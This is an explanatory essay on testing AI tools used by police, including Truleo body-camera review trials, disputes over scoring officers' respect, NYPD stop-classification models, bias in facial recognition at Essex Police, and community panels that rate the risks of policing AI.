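Researchers tested Truleo in two Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, in six-month trials in 2024. They randomly chose which of 90 officers could see the software's reports on their own work, and those officers' sergeants could see them too. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* gives the main results. Officers with access got more "highly professional" ratings, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They used force significantly less in Apache Junction.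 When the researchers combined the two departments, some analyses also showed less force, but the result was not robust once they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. (Anyone who tests enough outcomes will find a difference in one of them by luck.)

The software produced the professionalism ratings used to judge its own success, and officers could learn what raised their scores. The use of force is a better outcome to measure, since officers can't reduce it by adding words to a greeting. The researchers also planned to use the software's measure of gratitude among members of the public, according to *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body Worn Camera Review Technology*, a description of the project by its funder, Arnold Ventures. But a driver who thanks an officer for returning her licence may be satisfied, relieved or frightened.

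*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports "mixed but positive" results from trials in two large American agencies. "Substandard" encounters fell in a department under a court-supervised reform agreement, while "highly professional" encounters rose in the other, which had no outside oversight. The first department seems to have been Aurora, Colorado. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers there over six months. By the time the figures came out, the city had let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse.

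### Officers who liked the praise

The Arizona trials also showed how officers come to accept software that rates their work. Truleo can automatically email officers praise for encounters it rates highly. Casa Grande used this feature and Apache Junction turned it off. Watts and colleagues surveyed 84 officers about five months into the trials and found that those in Casa Grande were about 22 percentage points more likely to agree that Truleo was a good tool for assessing performance and met the needs it was designed for.

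Both departments used the same software, so officers in Casa Grande had no better reason than those in Apache Junction to think it accurate. Watts and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the software correctly identifies good policing, and that praise could make officers accept it even if it did not. The evidence is thin. The study compares only two departments, which may have differed in other ways, and 42% of the officers in Apache Junction remembered getting an email of praise, perhaps because supervisors could send praise through the system themselves.

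Officers who thought their department treated its staff fairly also had a better opinion of Truleo. But as in surveys of the public, contented people may simply answer both sets of questions favourably.

### Respectful according to whom?

A program that scores officers' courtesy might at least measure how courteous they are. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared scores from another program, TrustStat, with the judgments of people who had watched hundreds of clips of police in Virginia Beach. Officers who kept repeating commands got lower scores for respect (a correlation of −0.38), and officers whom the viewers thought more empathetic got higher ones (0.22). The scores therefore reflected some of what the viewers noticed, but a correlation of 0.22 means that the respect scores and empathy ratings share only about 5% of their variation. The company refused to tell the researchers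 how the program calculated its scores, citing trade secrets.

People also disagree about what respect is. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) had 27 people read transcripts of traffic stops by Los Angeles police and rate the respect that officers and drivers showed, from 1 to 5. Five of the raters had worked in law enforcement, two had a history of arrest or prison, and 20 had neither. A rater's group was the only characteristic that significantly predicted the ratings, with an effect of roughly half a point, while age, gender and race did not.

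One of the groups had only two people, so the finding may reflect those two more than people with a criminal record in general. A sample of 27 is also too small to rule out an effect of race, and a transcript leaves out tone of voice. But if the finding holds, a single courtesy score has to adopt somebody's idea of respect, and if a department hired retired officers to train its software, the score would reflect their idea. Golazizian and colleagues trained a language model to predict each group's ratings separately. Its best predictions about officers were off by about 0.35 to 0.7 points on average, about as large as the difference between the groups.

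### When the score becomes the target

Nishant Joshi, the police chief in Alameda, California, uses Truleo to supervise officers. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) describes him reading out the software's praise for a traffic stop: "The reason for the stop was quickly explained to the occupants." But an officer can quickly explain a reason that isn't the real one. When a Border Patrol tip-off leads officers to pull over a driver because of their bank records, the stop would earn the same praise if the officer quickly gave a lane change as the reason.

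If chiefs reward high scores, officers will look for the easiest way to raise them. Suppose an officer makes 10 necessary stops in a month, some of them tense, and the software rates six (60%) as highly professional. If she adds 10 friendly but needless stops and all of them get that rating, her score rises to 80%, even though the public is worse off. Stops rose in Chicago without any such software when McCarthy told officers to "sell" them.

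Software can examine the reasons too. New York's police have been under a court-appointed monitor since a federal judge found their stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional in 2013. The monitor's team watched random samples of body-camera footage and found that officers had not documented between 27% and 41% of their stops. Vital City's *Use AI to Analyze Body-Worn Camera Footage*, written by the researchers who work with the monitor, describes how they trained models on 2,858 encounters that the team and retired judges had already reviewed. Using only the words spoken, the models distinguished stops from casual encounters about 80% of the time and correctly classified whether officers had acted constitutionally over 70% of the time.

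The researchers found little or no racial difference in whether officers followed the law in stops that officers had recorded properly. In stops that officers had mislabelled as casual encounters, the estimated probability of a violation was 16% to 26% higher for Black and Hispanic people. A department that examined only its recorded stops would have missed almost all of this disparity.

The same researchers analysed 1,770 encounters in which officers had asked to search someone. The word "consent" came up in only 13% of them. In 17%, officers used some form of "do you mind", which is polite but confusing, because a person who wants to refuse may have to answer yes. Software that checks for rude language would not flag it.

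These models make too many mistakes to judge an officer, and the researchers propose using them only to choose which footage people should watch. According to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*, reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops by watching the quarter of the footage that the models select. They would expect to find a quarter of the stops in a random quarter of the footage.

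### Tests that could find a fault

The most direct test is to publish error rates by group, for both false matches and missed ones. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned from Cambridge researchers. At a threshold that avoided false matches of Black people, the system missed fewer of the Black people on the watchlist than of the others, so Black people on it were more likely to be caught. A force that counted only false matches would not have noticed this difference.

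A test like this needs volunteers whose identities the testers know, as in the National Physical Laboratory's work. Forces that use the same software and settings could share the cost. Some figures are public, including the laboratory's results and those the Metropolitan Police gave the High Court. Regular publication is less assured, because police forces do not have to use Britain's public register for government algorithms. Jorgensen and colleagues say that forces had published only two records there as of 2025.

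A randomised comparison shows whether a tool achieves what the police bought it for. Several forces have taken part in one, and the results don't always favour vendors. AI that drafts police reports is supposed to save officers time, but *No Man's Hand* (2024), a trial with 85 officers and 755 reports in one department, found no significant effect on how long the reports took. If a force is introducing a tool in stages anyway, it can choose at random who gets it first at little extra cost, apart from paying someone to analyse the results. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Draft Findings and Recommendation Field Testing Law Enforcement AI Tools* gives American police a checklist for testing a tool before they fully adopt it.

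Trials are poor at finding rare harms, however. London's cameras produced 12 false alerts in about nine months, so a trial there would need to run for years to show that one setting caused fewer false alerts than another. Trials also miss any fault that both sides of the comparison share, such as skewed crime records that mislead both software and human analysts.

A force can test a human reviewer by planting matches it knows to be correct or false in the reviewer's normal work and counting how many of each the reviewer confirms. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. As with the invented stops, the measure is the gap between the two rates. A reviewer who confirms 95% of correct matches and 90% of false ones has a gap of only five points and adds almost nothing to the software.

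The planted faces should include people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, because reviewers may catch errors about some groups more often than others. This requires some of the reviewers' time, photographs from volunteers, and a way to withdraw each false match before anyone acts on it. It is unclear whether any police force does this. The Home Office had not measured its operators' errors when it assured the public that operators checked every match.

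Some evidence suggests that officers need such a test. Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, let 60 people in Milwaukee use a crime map whose hot spots moved when they changed its settings. The seven law enforcement participants often accepted the first map they saw, while residents and technical experts were more inclined to change the settings and make new maps. Seven is a small sample, but police are the ones who would act on the map.

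Interviewing people whom the police stopped by mistake would give the force the half of the gap that it is least likely to know. The interviews would also show how long those stops lasted, whether officers apologised, and whether the people stopped now avoid the area. For live facial recognition, this would take little work. Eight of London's 12 false alerts led to contact with the person, so one interviewer could have spoken to all eight in a week, if the police had kept their details and they were willing to talk. An independent interviewer would probably get franker answers than an officer.

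Follow-up can't reach people affected by mistakes that nobody has identified, such as someone detectives questioned after a bad database match and then dropped as a suspect. It is also unclear whether any force follows up routinely. The public knows what happened to Shaun Thompson because he sued.

The last safeguard is an auditor who can stop the police from using a system. This power gives a force a reason to look for faults and makes it harder to keep using a faulty system, though unlike the other tests it doesn't find faults itself. The West Midlands committee could only advise, Britain's data protection audits looked at governance more than accuracy, and the planned British watchdog would have to ask a court to stop a system's use. The main drawback for the police is that they could lose a tool they rely on, perhaps because of a fault they could have fixed.

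Police officers have managed to halt AI that monitored them. Watts and colleagues note that police unions in Seattle and in Vallejo, California, pushed to stop AI review of body-camera footage, and Vallejo's chief ended it under that pressure. Members of the public who appear in the footage have no comparable power. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a legal evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing and democratic approval before police use such software, and argues that the public should own the footage. Otherwise, outsiders need police permission to check the software.

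### Panels that set the limits

Members of the public could also decide in advance which uses of AI are too risky. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this at a one-day workshop in Britain with 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics. About half were from ethnic minorities. Working in mixed groups, and with racial bias in mind, they rated each of 13 uses of AI as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable.

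They were fairly open to AI. Only three uses had an average rating worse than medium:

| Use of AI | Groups that rated it | Groups that found it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 4 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 5 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 5 | 2 |

The participants objected to predicting reoffending at all, not just to how police might do it. They accepted crime hot spot maps, but not the use of arrest records to draw them or the aim of making more arrests. They thought AI review of body-camera footage could improve officers' conduct, though some pointed out that officers can turn their cameras off. All three groups that assessed live facial recognition rated it medium risk. The participants wanted police to use it only for serious crime, check for bias in both the watchlist and the software, and be open about the results.

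Most groups first asked whether a tool worked, but the organisers had given them little information to answer that. The information sheet for each use described an example, its aims and its known risks, but the sheets included hardly any error rates. According to the sheet on predicting reoffending, the best models were right just under 70% of the time. According to the sheet on facial recognition, earlier systems had made more mistakes about Black people, and the Metropolitan Police claimed to have settings without a significant difference. That sheet didn't include how often the system was wrong. Jorgensen and colleagues meant the sheets to start a conversation, not to be complete, and participants could not have studied test results for 13 tools in one day.

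The workshop took place before Essex Police paused its cameras. Participants had made their approval conditional on checks for bias, and a few months later a check found bias. Nobody has reported asking the participants again since then. The West Midlands committee, by contrast, had seen the accuracy figure for the model it rejected.

Jorgensen and colleagues warn that their participants were all willing to work with the police, and that most came from the network of a police plan for improving relations with Black communities. The study therefore didn't include people who reject such cooperation. They also say that a police force or company would misuse the study by citing it as evidence of community support for a technology. A force that can say it consulted the community can make its process look fair, whether or not the community saw the error rates.

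A police force could test how much a panel's approval depends on missing information by giving half of the groups a sheet with the tool's error rates and the other half a sheet without them. If the informed groups were much less willing to approve the tool, some of the other groups' approval would be undeserved. If both halves gave similar ratings, the force would have much better grounds for saying that people accept the tool as it is. The test would add one page for each group, but somebody would need to have measured the errors first.
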